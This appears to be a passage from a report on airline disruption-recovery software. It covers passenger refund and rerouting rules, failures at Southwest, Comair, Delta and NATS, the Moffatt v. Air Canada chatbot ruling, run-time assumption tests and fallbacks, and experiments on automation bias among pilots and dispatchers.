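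Reservation systems normally use a method like these to protect ordinary sales. The risk is greater with a separate recovery tool that works from a copy of the seat counts, so a buyer should ask the vendor which system takes precedence. Neither method helps if controllers later switch to a smaller aircraft. The seats shown as free may also include some that the airline plans to oversell, which is risky on a day when nearly everyone turns up.

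### Passengers a fast match gets wrong

A seat can be free and still be useless to the person who gets it.

| Passenger | What the program can miss | How the error shows | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child travelling alone | The airline may not accept the child on a connection, and a named adult has to meet the flight | Staff refuse the child, or nobody is waiting at the other end | At check-in or after landing |
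| Wheelchair user | A powered chair may not fit through a smaller aircraft's hold door, and changing planes takes longer | Loaders can't take the chair, or the next flight leaves without the passenger | At the gate or the connecting airport |
| Family on one booking | The flight has room for only some of them | Parents and children get different flights | When they compare messages, or at the gate |
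| Passenger without a transit visa | The new route goes through another country | Staff refuse to let the passenger travel | At check-in |
| Passenger on a partner-airline ticket | The partner has to recognise the changed ticket | The partner's desk finds a reservation but no valid ticket | At the partner's check-in, possibly days later on the way home |

Most of these errors surface only at an airport, after the passenger has relied on the new booking for hours. The transit error is especially easy to make. Many foreign travellers need a visa just to change planes in the United States, so the fastest route may go through New York and be unusable for many of the passengers who need rebooking. The airline may not have their passport details until they check in.

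A program that measures success by arrival time would count some rebookings as solved even though US law lets a disabled passenger decline them and get a refund. Under the refund rule, 14 CFR Part 260, which the US Department of Transportation (2024) amended that August, sending a disabled passenger through a different connecting airport counts as a significant change even if the passenger arrives on time. If the passenger decides not to travel because of it, the airline owes a refund to that passenger and to anyone on the same booking who doesn't want to go on alone. The same applies if the replacement aircraft lacks an accessibility feature the passenger needs.

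Families can end up seated apart even when they stay on the same flight. Passenger Terminal Today's *EU lawmakers secure deal on updated air passenger rights* reports that revised EU rules will require airlines to seat children under 14 next to an accompanying adult at no extra charge, with the same right for disabled passengers and pregnant women. So a tool that rebooks passengers will have to check the seat map as well as the number of free seats.

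The simplest safeguard is to let the tool hold seats for these passengers but have a person confirm them. If 5% of 2,000 affected bookings need this and each takes six minutes, the work takes ten hours, or one hour for ten agents. The filter relies on booking data, so it will miss passengers who didn't request wheelchair help in advance and families whose members booked separately. The airline's message should therefore include a question about whether the new flight works for everyone travelling, and a quick way to answer no.

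### Refunds and rerouting in the US and the EU

In the United States, a passenger whose flight the airline cancels can refuse the alternative it offers and get a refund, whatever the cause and even on a non-refundable ticket. The same right applies after a significant change. Significant changes include arriving at least three hours late on a domestic trip or six on an international one, an extra connection, a different departure or arrival airport, or a lower cabin. The airline has seven business days to refund a credit card payment and 20 calendar days to refund other payments.

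The rule also covers people who don't reply. If a passenger ignores an offer of another flight and that flight leaves without them, the airline must refund them without waiting for a request. It also can't treat silence as acceptance of a voucher. A tool that marks a booking "resolved" once it has sent a new itinerary could drop these passengers from the list just as their refunds fall due.

Airlines promise in their customer service plans to reroute passengers on cancelled flights. Federal rules don't give every such passenger a right to rerouting, but the government can hold airlines to their promises. By December 2023, the ten largest US airlines all guaranteed free rebooking and meals when they were at fault, and nine guaranteed hotels, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

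The list of causes that count as the airline's fault is about to change. Marketplace's *If your next flight gets delayed or canceled, compensation could look different* (2026) lists ten causes that will no longer count, including medical emergencies, cyberattacks on airlines that comply with security rules, and unscheduled repairs that cannot wait. The change was due in October, but CBS News' *Airline delay rule that could affect hotel, meal vouchers pushed back* (2026) reports that it has been postponed to 1 February 2027 and that refund rights will not change. A tool that decides who gets a hotel will depend on the cause someone entered early in the disruption. If technicians later find that the repair could have waited, the tool has to correct its decision and notify the passengers who were refused.

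Under EU Regulation (EC) No 261/2004, a passenger on a cancelled flight may choose a refund, rerouting at the earliest opportunity, or rerouting at a later date, so an automatic rebooking is only an offer. The airline must provide meals and any necessary hotel room while passengers wait, and it may owe €250 to €600 in compensation unless extraordinary circumstances caused the cancellation.

A revision of EU261 will put a time limit on the offer of rerouting. The European Parliament voted 646 to 12 for it in July, according to its *Air passenger rights* (2026). Under the revision, a passenger who chooses the earliest rerouting must receive an alternative within three hours, according to CAPA's *EU reaches agreement on EU261 passenger rights regulation revisions* (2026). SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026) says that passengers who get no such offer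 may arrange their own travel and claim up to 400% of the ticket price, which is up to €320 on an €80 ticket. It also says that most of the new rules will apply from 23 October 2027.

This makes a slow or inaccurate rebooking tool expensive for an airline. Offering a seat that doesn't exist probably won't meet the deadline. SkyRefund also points out that the airline must send claim instructions within 96 hours, but only for delays that it considers eligible for compensation. SkyRefund makes its money from claims, so it has a reason to stress this problem, but its reasoning is sound. If an airline's software records the wrong cause for a delay, affected passengers may never learn that they could have claimed.

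### What Southwest's passengers were owed

Southwest lost track of its crews in December 2022, disrupting the travel of more than two million passengers. A year later, the US Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on the airline, 30 times the department's previous record for a consumer protection penalty. It found that Southwest had failed to notify over a million passengers promptly, had given hundreds of thousands inadequate help by phone, and had not paid thousands of refunds promptly or properly.

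Passengers could tell that the phone system was failing because callers heard a busy signal, and for several days Southwest's website warned of hold times averaging more than two hours. Notification failures were harder to notice, because a passenger who receives no message may assume that the flight is on time. Some messages went out after the scheduled departure, and many people learned that their flight was cancelled only after driving to the airport.

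Southwest's refund website asked for a first name, a last name and a six-character booking code. If a passenger typed a zero for the letter O, the software rejected the request as invalid without showing an error message. The site also didn't ask for contact details, so Southwest had no easy way to follow up. Thousands of people believed they had applied for a refund, and Southwest identified and paid them only after government auditors found the problem.

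Two more faults affected people who had typed everything correctly. The site handled only flights from 24 December to 2 January but did not display these dates for its first few days, and requests for flights from 21 to 23 December went unprocessed. Southwest also reused booking codes. When its refund process matched a code to the wrong passenger, Southwest rejected a valid request because the names didn't match.

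As far as the order shows, none of this software planned flights or used AI, but its output still fits the definition of a silent wrong answer. A simple fix would have been to display "We can't find a booking with this name and code", so that passengers could notice most of the typing errors and correct them in seconds.

Southwest settled without admitting any violation. It maintained that very few refunds were late, and that under the regulation a refund isn't due until the passenger submits a complete and accurate request. That argument might work against a passenger who ignored an error message, but it is much weaker when the airline's own site gave no sign that anything was missing.

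Only $35 million of the penalty was payable in cash. Southwest got $72 million of credit for promising $90 million in vouchers over three years, and $33 million for loyalty points it had already given out. In December 2025, the US Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) replaced the last $11 million of cash with a credit for the airline's investment in its operations control centre, so Southwest paid the Treasury $24 million.

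The department justified the credit by citing Southwest's better rankings among the ten largest US airlines. In the order, it cites the rise in flights completed and a move from sixth to third for punctuality, and attributes both to the airline's investments, "particularly" the one in the control centre.

The rankings don't show that. The 2022 figures include the December collapse, when Southwest cancelled more than 1% of a year's flights, even assuming it flew its holiday peak of about 4,000 flights a day all year. Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown* (2023) gives its cancellation rate for nearly all of 2023 as 0.9%. Southwest therefore probably cancelled more flights in those few days than in all of 2023, and avoiding another collapse would have moved it up the rankings without new software.

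The control centre also accounted for only about a ninth of the more than $1 billion that Southwest invested in its operations. The rest went to areas such as ground and crew operations, which could also have improved punctuality. Southwest's ranking can also rise because competitors have a bad year. A fairer test would compare how fast Southwest recovered from similar storms before and after each tool went live, and how fast other airlines recovered from the same storms. The order doesn't make this comparison. It also credits Southwest for punctuality and completed flights, but the original penalty concerned refunds, notifications and phone help, which neither ranking measures.

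### When a chatbot explains the rules

Passengers who can't get through by phone may ask the airline's chatbot. The best-known case of an airline chatbot giving a wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a traveller could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but Air Canada refused the reduction because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

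The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have read that page and that the airline wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that an airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot, and that customers have no reason to trust one part over another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

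The ruling doesn't bind courts, even in British Columbia, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether it used a language model. But the reasoning would apply equally to a rebooking assistant. This was a typical silent error. The answer was specific and polite and included a deadline, and Moffatt learned it was wrong only after paying for the flights.

The new EU rules will create many chances for a similar mistake. A stranded passenger may ask whether she can buy a ticket on another airline and claim the money back. The answer will depend on whether the airline made an offer within three hours, what her original ticket cost, and whether the flight falls under the new rules. If a chatbot doesn't mention that her claim is limited to 400% of the original ticket price, she could lose several hundred euros. The chatbot should take these facts from the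 booking and the current rule, and pass the question to a person if any are missing.

No published figure has turned up for how often airline chatbots get such things wrong, and neither has a 2025 or 2026 ruling like Moffatt's. The lack of rulings is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because someone wrongly told that she isn't owed a hotel will often pay for one herself. An airline could estimate the error rate roughly by having staff check a random sample of conversations against the rules in force on the day of each conversation. If they found 10 wrong answers in 200, the true rate would probably be between about 2% and 9%.

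## Detecting broken assumptions and falling back to manual work

Checks on individual crews, duty days and seats catch individual mistakes. But a severe storm can break the assumptions the whole tool depends on, so that many outputs are wrong at once even though each looks normal. An airline has to notice this on the day and be able to keep flying without the tool.

### Turning assumptions into tests

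An *assumption* is something that must be true for the tool's output to be valid. The vendor's manual lists some assumptions, but others are found only by asking the tool's builders what would make a plan worthless. On a storm day, an assumption is useful only if it has a number that software can measure, a limit for that number, and an action to take when the limit is crossed.

Three actions cover most cases. The tool can show the plan with a warning, withhold the plan or the affected part of it and show the reason, or stop, in which case staff switch to manual work. The limits below are illustrations, and an airline would have to set its own from past disruptions.

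| Assumption | Test | Example limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedulers enter crew changes promptly | Age of the oldest change not yet in the record | 30 minutes; 60 minutes | Warn; withhold |
| The volume of changes is one the system can handle | Hourly and monthly totals, compared with the highest it has handled before | 90%; 100% | Warn; stop unless the vendor confirms there is room |
| The plan covers the whole disruption | Flights without a crew or aircraft in the six hours after the plan ends | More than 5 | Withhold until the solver has run with a longer horizon |
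| Today resembles the days used to build and test the tool | Distance from the most similar past days | Greater than on 99% of past days | Withhold learned predictions; warn on the solver's plans |
| Controllers' own information agrees with the records | Share of the last 40 proposals that controllers changed or rejected | 25% | Withhold and look for the cause |

The horizon test detects plans that only move the disruption to the next day. The solver's cost can't show this, so a separate program has to count what is missing after the plan ends.

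The override test works because controllers hear things by phone that never reach the records. Suppose they normally change 10% of the tool's proposals. If nothing is wrong and each decision is independent, the chance that they change 10 or more out of 40 is about 0.5%. A share that high is a good reason to look for a common cause, such as one airport whose updates have stopped. A low share is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because controllers may be too busy to question the proposals.

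Assumptions can also fail after the software calculates a plan, so it should run the tests when it displays the plan and again when a controller accepts it.

### Why a confidence score can stay high

Many learned predictors attach a probability to each answer. That probability comes from the same formula as the prediction and can be wrong for the same reason, so it is not a reliable test for broken assumptions.

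Take an invented predictor that estimates the chance that an inbound crew will make its next flight. It uses only the planned connection time in minutes, m:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − 30) / 10))

A 30-minute connection gives 50%, and a 60-minute connection gives about 95%. The airline fitted the formula to ordinary days with connections of 20 to 90 minutes. On a storm day, controllers delay the next flight by five hours because the crew's present airport has closed. The connection is now 360 minutes, and p is so close to 100% that the screen shows 100%, but the crew doesn't arrive. The formula depends only on how far the connection is from 30 minutes, so it doesn't account for whether the predictor's builders had data from such a day. More complicated models can fail in the same way.

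An *out-of-distribution test* separately checks whether an input resembles the data used to build the model. The simplest version compares each field with its past range, and would reject 360 minutes. A better version checks combinations of fields. It might describe each day by its share of cancelled flights, number of closed bases, average delay and crew changes per hour, then measure how far today is from the most similar days on record. With the limit at the 99th percentile, this version would flag three or four days in an ordinary year.

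*Abstention* means the tool gives no answer when the test fails. Suppose a predictor would get 100 of 1,000 estimates badly wrong. If it abstains on the 200 least familiar inputs, and those include 60 of the bad estimates, then 40 of the remaining 800 are badly wrong and the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Staff have to judge the other 200 cases themselves, probably mostly on the busiest days. A buyer should therefore ask for the error rate among the answers given and the share of cases with no answer, both measured on storm days.

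Tests for unfamiliar conditions can also detect a problem too late. The model that Dawson and colleagues built did not flag the first day of Southwest's collapse as unusual. No such test would have caught the false Denver record, because it looked normal.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose 2% of a tool's plans are bad. A monitor flags 95% of the bad plans and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. For 1,000 plans the result is:

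| | Bad plans | Good plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| No alarm | 1 | 931 | 932 |

Only 19 of the 68 alarms, or about 28%, are real, even though the monitor catches nearly all the bad plans and wrongly flags only 5% of the good ones. Good plans are so much more common that this 5% accounts for the other 49 alarms.

Catching every bad plan would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, to 20 of 69, or 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to about 66%. So when a vendor quotes only the share of bad plans its monitor catches, the airline should also ask for the false-alarm rate.

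The share of alarms that are real also depends on the day. If 20% of plans are bad during a storm, the same monitor gives 230 alarms per 1,000 plans, and 190 of them (83%) are real. Staff who learned on quiet days that most alarms are false may keep dismissing them during a storm, when most are real.

A monitor can still be worth having when only 28% of its alarms are real, if each alarm is quick to check. At five minutes each, 68 phone calls take 5 hours 40 minutes and find 19 bad plans, or about 18 minutes of work per bad plan. That is time well spent if the flight would otherwise have no pilots, but it doesn't justify stopping the tool at every alarm. Alarms this unreliable should lead to a warning or a withheld assignment, and the airline should stop the tool only for tests that rarely give false alarms.

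### When the crew desk falls behind

One of the most useful tests, the age of the oldest waiting change, requires no learned model. Suppose 120 crew changes an hour reach a desk that can process 90. The queue grows by 30 an hour, so after eight hours 240 changes are waiting. If staff take them in order, a change that arrives at that moment will take

240 / 90 ≈ 2.7 hours

to enter the record. The change they are entering at the end of the eighth hour came in two hours earlier. A solver that runs then will plan with crew positions that are two hours out of date, although no program has failed and no scheduler has made a mistake.

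However, the queue gives early warning. After only an hour and a half, 45 changes are waiting and the delay reaches 30 minutes. If new changes fall to 60 an hour once the storm has passed, the backlog shrinks by 30 an hour and takes another eight hours to clear. Handling changes for the next departures first would protect those flights but leave tomorrow's records wrong for longer.

A recovery tool can add to schedulers' backlog if they have to enter its reassignments or phone the crews themselves. Each new plan then creates more work, so rerunning the solver every fifteen minutes may do more harm than good.

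### Comair in 2004

Comair, a regional airline that Delta owned, lost its crew system on Christmas Eve 2004 because of a volume limit that nobody knew about. *Review of December 2004 Holiday Air Travel Disruptions* (Mead, 2005) gives the fullest account, though Mead, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, relied on the airline's data without validating them. According to the review, snow and ice at the Cincinnati hub led Comair to cancel or delay 3,100 of its 3,400 flights from 22 to 24 December, and schedulers made 6,200 changes to crew trips over those days. The crew system, which Comair had installed in 1986, could process 32,000 trip transactions a month. It reached that number at about 22:00 on the 24th and shut down.

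Neither Comair nor the vendor, SBS International, knew of the limit, so they could not have set an alert for it. But they could have set one for the highest monthly total the system had handled. From January to November, Comair had averaged about 25,800 transactions a month and never exceeded 30,000. At the storm's average pace of roughly 2,070 changes a day, the count would have passed 30,000 about a day before the shutdown. That might have been enough warning, since Comair later restored the system within 24 hours by removing the transactions for cancelled flights, which it could perhaps have done beforehand.

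Comair had a manual backup. Staff had used it successfully to schedule seven flights on paper during a four-hour power cut the previous January. On Christmas Day the airline had 1,100 flights, and the failed system also checked duty and rest limits. Managers decided that the paper method could support only a few flights and cancelled the whole day's schedule, apart from three late departures from the 24th that took children travelling alone out of Cincinnati. The system was working again that night, but crews and aircraft were in the wrong places, and full operations did not resume until the 29th.

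Comair then split the system into one module for pilots and one for flight attendants, each with its own limit of 32,000, and began producing a daily report of the running total. The report is the simplest kind of run-time monitor, and Comair could have set one up before the storm with very little effort.

### Delta in 2024

Delta's failure in July 2024 looks more like an overloaded desk, but the public evidence is weaker. On Friday 19 July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers running Microsoft Windows. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told customers that a crew-tracking tool was then "unable to effectively process the unprecedented number of changes". CIO Dive reported that Delta cancelled 32% of its flights on Friday and 36% on Sunday, two days after the update.

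Delta's operations did not appear fully normal again until Thursday the 25th, four days after most other major carriers had nearly recovered (Webster, 2024). Flying's *IT Outage Cost Delta Air Lines $500 Million* reports that for nearly a week the disruption to crew tracking kept the airline from locating the pilots and flight attendants it needed. The $500 million is Delta's own figure, which Bastian gave while criticising CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

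The rise in cancellations from Friday to Sunday is consistent with a growing backlog but doesn't prove there was one, because Bastian's statement allows for two explanations. The outage may have damaged the tool, or the tool may have been sound but too slow for the number of changes. Either way, Delta's staff could see the failure, but how many wrong crew assignments they carried out in the meantime is unknown. No public technical report on the tool, comparable to Mead's on Comair, has turned up.

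### What is known about Winter Storm Fern

The evidence about crew scheduling during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026 is even thinner. American Airlines clearly recovered more slowly than its rivals, and it blamed the weather. On the Tuesday after the storm, Delta had the second-most cancellations among mainline US airlines, with about 93 according to The Points Guy, roughly a tenth of American's total.

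The best evidence about American's software is indirect. View from the Wing's blog post *American Airlines Left Hundreds of Flight Attendants Sleeping In Airports* reproduces minutes from a meeting of the flight attendants' union. According to the minutes, the airline's "Crew Recovery Tool" could not repair the huge number of broken crew sequences, and the centre to which the airline sent flight attendants could not book hotel rooms. The minutes also state that the tool "did not work as agreed by both the Union and the Company", which could mean either that both sides agree the tool failed or that it did not work in the way they had agreed. The minutes don't identify the vendor or the kind of software.

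When a tool can't repair a sequence, the failure is visible, but the blog also describes something closer to a silent error. It claims that American did not know when crews reached their hotels, so it could not tell when they had completed their legal rest, and that some flights boarded before anyone realised the crew was not allowed to work. The quoted minutes do not confirm this. In CBS News' *Days of delays leave passengers stranded at DFW International Airport*, passengers describe boarding aircraft that waited for hours and never left. That is consistent with the claim, but ordinary problems with ice or duty limits could also explain it. American's records of crew release times could show whether the claim is true, but the airline has not published them.

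### When a system stops on purpose

The UK's flight-plan system failed differently in 2023, because it stopped to avoid passing on data it could not resolve. NATS, which controls en-route air traffic over the UK, used a program to convert flight plans for its controllers. At 08:32 on 28 August, a public holiday, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and selected the code DVL. DVL stands for both Deauville in France, near the exit from UK airspace, and Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached the UK.

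The program had found a flight plan in which the aircraft left the UK before entering it. According to NATS, it then shut itself down so that no controller would receive inaccurate information. A backup took over on separate hardware, but it ran the same software, received the same plan and stopped too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

The plan broke no rule and each of its fields was valid, so a test of each field's range would have accepted it. The fault occurred only when a plan combined six features, which had not happened in more than 15 million earlier plans. NATS had described the right way to handle duplicate codes in a design document, but the manufacturer missed it when writing the software.

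The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reports that staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 for the program in a busy period. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total, but it caused no safety incident.

NATS defended the decision to stop. The program could not determine whether one plan or many were corrupt, and it could not drop the plan because later messages about a flight may amend earlier ones. The panel still concluded that the design should have handled the bad plan better, for example by quarantining it. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received a plan that had already stopped the primary.

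The panel has the better argument. Stopping was the safe choice for a program that could not isolate the plan, but a better design would have let it set the plan aside and continue. NATS staff already entered a small number of rejected plans by hand every day. The program could have quarantined this plan and every later message about the same flight, and sent them to those staff with an alarm. If a second, unrelated plan had then failed, the case for stopping everything would have been much stronger.

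The same reasoning applies to a recovery tool. Let S be the cost of stopping, H the extra cost of continuing if the fault is widespread, and p the chance that it is. On cost alone, the airline should stop when

p × H > S

If stopping the system for two hours costs $200,000 and a widespread fault would cost $4 million, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a widespread fault is above 5%. Usually nobody knows that probability. Withholding one crew's assignment while a scheduler investigates costs little and shows whether the fault is confined to that crew. This cost comparison doesn't apply to assignments that may be illegal or unsafe, which the airline has to withhold whatever the delay costs.

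The United States may have had a similar case on 13 November 2026. In Chicago Crusader's *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown* (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says the FAA shut the system down because overloaded routers in the air traffic network began sending inconsistent information. The article reports more than 6,000 cancelled departures by that evening. But CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who say a network update caused a reboot and a crash, which would make the shutdown less deliberate. Both accounts are early, and the investigation is continuing.

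| | Comair, 2004 | UK air traffic, 2023 | Delta, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system could not handle | More than 32,000 transactions in a month | One valid flight plan with a rare combination of features | The number of crew changes after an outage |
| What the system did | Shut down | Stopped itself to avoid passing on bad data | Fell behind |
| Manual capacity | A few of 1,100 daily flights | About 60 plans an hour instead of 800 | Not published |
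| Time to repair the system | About 24 hours | About 6 hours | Crew tracking disrupted for nearly a week |
| Time until operations were normal | More than 4 days | Flight limits lifted the same day; passenger backlog for the rest of the week | About 6 days |
| Best evidence | Government report using airline data | Company report and independent review | Company statements and press reports |

### Falling back to manual work

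At Comair and in the UK, repairing the computer took much less time than repairing the schedule. A fallback procedure therefore has to cover both the outage and the days after it.

To fall back to manual work, staff first remove the tool's permission to change records, and do the same for the rebooking program and any automatic jobs that use the tool's output. They save a copy of the records as they stand. They also have to find anything still waiting in a queue. In the UK, engineers had paused new messages, but the faulty plan was in a different queue, which sent it again each time they reconnected the system.

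One named person should have the authority to order the freeze. NATS had nobody with overall responsibility for the incident, and its teams had different ideas of how long their four hours of stored flight data would protect them. The written procedure should also set a time limit for calling the vendor, perhaps 30 minutes. NATS contacted the manufacturer after four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

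Next, the airline makes an early cut in its flights, to a number staff can handle by hand. In the backlog example, suppose changes are proportional to flights. After eight hours, 240 changes are waiting. To clear them in four hours, the desk can accept only 30 new ones an hour, so the airline has to cancel three-quarters of its flights during that time. If it had acted after two hours, with 60 changes waiting, the desk could have accepted 75 an hour and still cleared the backlog in four hours, and cancelling 37.5% of flights would have been enough. Real cuts have to be somewhat deeper because each cancellation creates more changes. NATS reduced traffic in steps for the same reason, from 360 flights an hour at 11:00 to 60 at 12:30 and 30 at 13:00, as its stored data became less accurate.

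To make cuts early, an airline also needs early warning. UK airlines and airports could not question NATS directly until more than three hours after the failure, and most told the panel that earlier notice would have helped them prepare, even if the problem had then gone away. NATS worried that precautionary warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. An airline must likewise decide whether to warn its own airport staff and crews early. If warned, they can at least delay decisions that are hard to reverse.

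The announcement should give the right cause. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2007) found that a Comair press release appeared to blame the weather alone for cancellations that the computer failure had caused, which may have affected how employees answered passengers' requests for help.

With fewer flights to run, schedulers can confirm where the crews are, starting with those due out first. Comair's repair is a useful example. The airline went back to its records of 21 December, before the storm, and added only the flights that had operated since then. This removed every forecast that had not come true. The corrected records did not show where each crew had slept or when their rest began, so an airline still has to ask the crews.

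An airline should restart the solver in stages. NATS isolated the faulty flight plan, processed a batch of test plans, ran further checks, and resumed automatic processing at 14:27. It began to ease the traffic limits almost an hour later and lifted the last of them at 18:03. An airline could first have schedulers compare the solver's plans with their own, without carrying out the solver's plans. It could then accept the solver's plans for one fleet at one base, and extend this to other fleets and bases if the tests in the first table keep passing for, say, two hours.

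The conditions for each stage should measure what failed. On 24 July, Delta Air Lines (2024) cited the highest midday throughput at its Atlanta hub since the outage as a sign that customers, crews and aircraft were moving normally. Throughput is a reasonable sign that passengers are moving normally, but an airline can move many people through a hub while some crew records are still wrong. The age of the oldest unprocessed change and the share of crews with confirmed positions are better grounds for turning a crew solver back on.

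Finally, somebody has to audit the plans that staff carried out. NATS examined radar data, flight data and safety reports from 08:32 to 17:00 and found no safety events linked to the failure. For a recovery tool, the audit period should start earlier, when every assumption test last passed, because silent errors may come before the first alarm. The auditors compare each crew's assignment with check-in times, aircraft movements and hotel records, and look for duties that exceeded the limit or followed too little rest. In the United States they should finish within ten days, the deadline for reporting long duty extensions to the FAA.

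For less serious matters, such as hotel bookings, auditors can check a random sample. If they check 300 and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If they find a bad plan from before the first alarm, a limit was too loose or a test was missing, and the airline should correct that before the next storm.

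## Helping controllers catch a bad recommendation

Run-time tests can block some bad plans, but the rest reach a controller, who accepts or rejects them. That decision is a safeguard only if controllers reject bad plans that look good. A dispatcher's legal power to stop a flight doesn't help if the dispatcher sees no reason to use it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can lead people to follow its suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Experiments with pilots, dispatchers and nurses give some idea of how strong the tendency is and which screen designs make it worse.

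### How controllers decide under pressure

Fogaça and colleagues studied the Brazilian control centre using naturalistic decision-making, a field that looks at how experienced people make decisions in their real jobs. They combined observations and interviews with company documents, mapped how each desk's work affects the others, and analysed decisions with Klein's *recognition-primed decision model*.

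In this model, an expert controller notices cues that match a situation she has handled before, rather than listing every option and scoring it. The match gives her a goal, a likely action and an expectation of what will happen next. She imagines carrying out the action and goes ahead if it seems to work. If events then differ from what she expected, she reconsiders what kind of situation she is in.

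The researchers found that staff looked for signs of trouble and moved resources even on normal days. They also describe earlier studies of how experience shapes decisions. Bruce and Gray found that controllers who used to work in crew scheduling tend to try crew solutions first. Richters and colleagues found that controllers in a simulation sometimes split an unfamiliar disruption into smaller, familiar ones, which saved time and led to better decisions.

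A recommendation could interfere with this process, because it supplies the action before the controller has worked out the situation. In the Denver example, a controller who first thinks about the snow in Chicago will expect crews from there to be late. If she sees the finished plan first, she may only imagine carrying it out with the crew position shown on the screen, and it will seem to work. This is an inference from the model, since the Brazilian study did not test a recommendation tool, but experiments in flight planning did.

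### What pilots did with a poor suggestion

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a program for rerouting a flight around bad weather. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Ten pilots used each of three designs:

- **Sketching:** the pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, times and best altitudes.
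- **Suggestion on request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestion:** the computer also proposed a route as soon as the case began.

All three designs gave access to the same weather data, and every pilot worked through the same four cases.

The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, tested what happens when the computer's model is inadequate. The program treated the weather forecast as certain. Its default eastern route passed between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. A western route was safer. One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, as did three of those who could request suggestions and four of those who received one automatically.

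With groups this small, the gap between one and four could be due to chance. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about 15% of the time. But the pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help explain why they accepted a poor route.

Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups, so they were not simply being lazy. Several planned a western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then fell back on the computer's route without considering that the forecast there might be wrong. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Asking people to compare a recommendation with an alternative may therefore not be enough, because they may reject the alternative for a minor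 fault and accept the recommendation by default.

Drawing the route seems to have made pilots think harder about the forecast. In the first case, the ten pilots who sketched had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the part closest to the storm. Six of them stayed farther from the storm than the computer's route did. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 18 took the computer's route, often after looking only at the national map. Both routes were reasonable in that case.

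Sketching also led to mistakes. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots flew south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions took the faster northern route. In the San Antonio case, one sketching pilot went all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

These results give a rough estimate of how often the computer can be wrong before its suggestions stop helping. Automatic suggestions prevented a slow route in 40% of attempts when the computer was right, and raised the share of poor routes by 30 percentage points when it was wrong. If a slow route and a poor route are equally bad, suggestions help as long as the computer is wrong less than 57% of the time. If the poor route is 100 times as bad, the computer has to be wrong less than about 1.3% of the time. The percentages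 come from two cases with ten pilots per group, so the only reliable conclusion is that a tool can improve the average decision and still do more harm than good.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, discuss a similar pattern from a review of many experiments, where more automation improves performance when it works and worsens performance when it fails. They were replying to critics who question whether the pattern holds in complex workplaces, so the size of the effect in a control centre is uncertain.

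A NASA report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, whose work is closer to recovery planning. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, draw on results from 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots. They conclude that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation and judge the alternatives, and that a poor one can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. Their results suggest that controllers should look at the disruption themselves before they see a solver's plan.

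### When the tool leaves out an important fact

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea more directly with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot had to choose a diversion airport in each of three emergencies, using one of four versions of a program. Every version had a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and the fuel left on arrival.

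The first version gave no further help. The second sorted the table and recommended up to three airports once an emergency occurred. The third gave *continuous support*, meaning pilots could use the table throughout the flight and the program highlighted possible problems, but it never recommended an airport. The fourth combined continuous support with recommendations in an emergency.

In the last scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The program ranked Hanover first because it is close and had good weather. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and the program did not account for that traffic. The researchers counted the pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic.

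| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant, and the size of that effect is very uncertain. The best estimate is a sixfold increase, but the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 39. Pilots who asked also learned that Hanover was one of three airports the airline preferred, which gave them a reason to choose it apart from the program.

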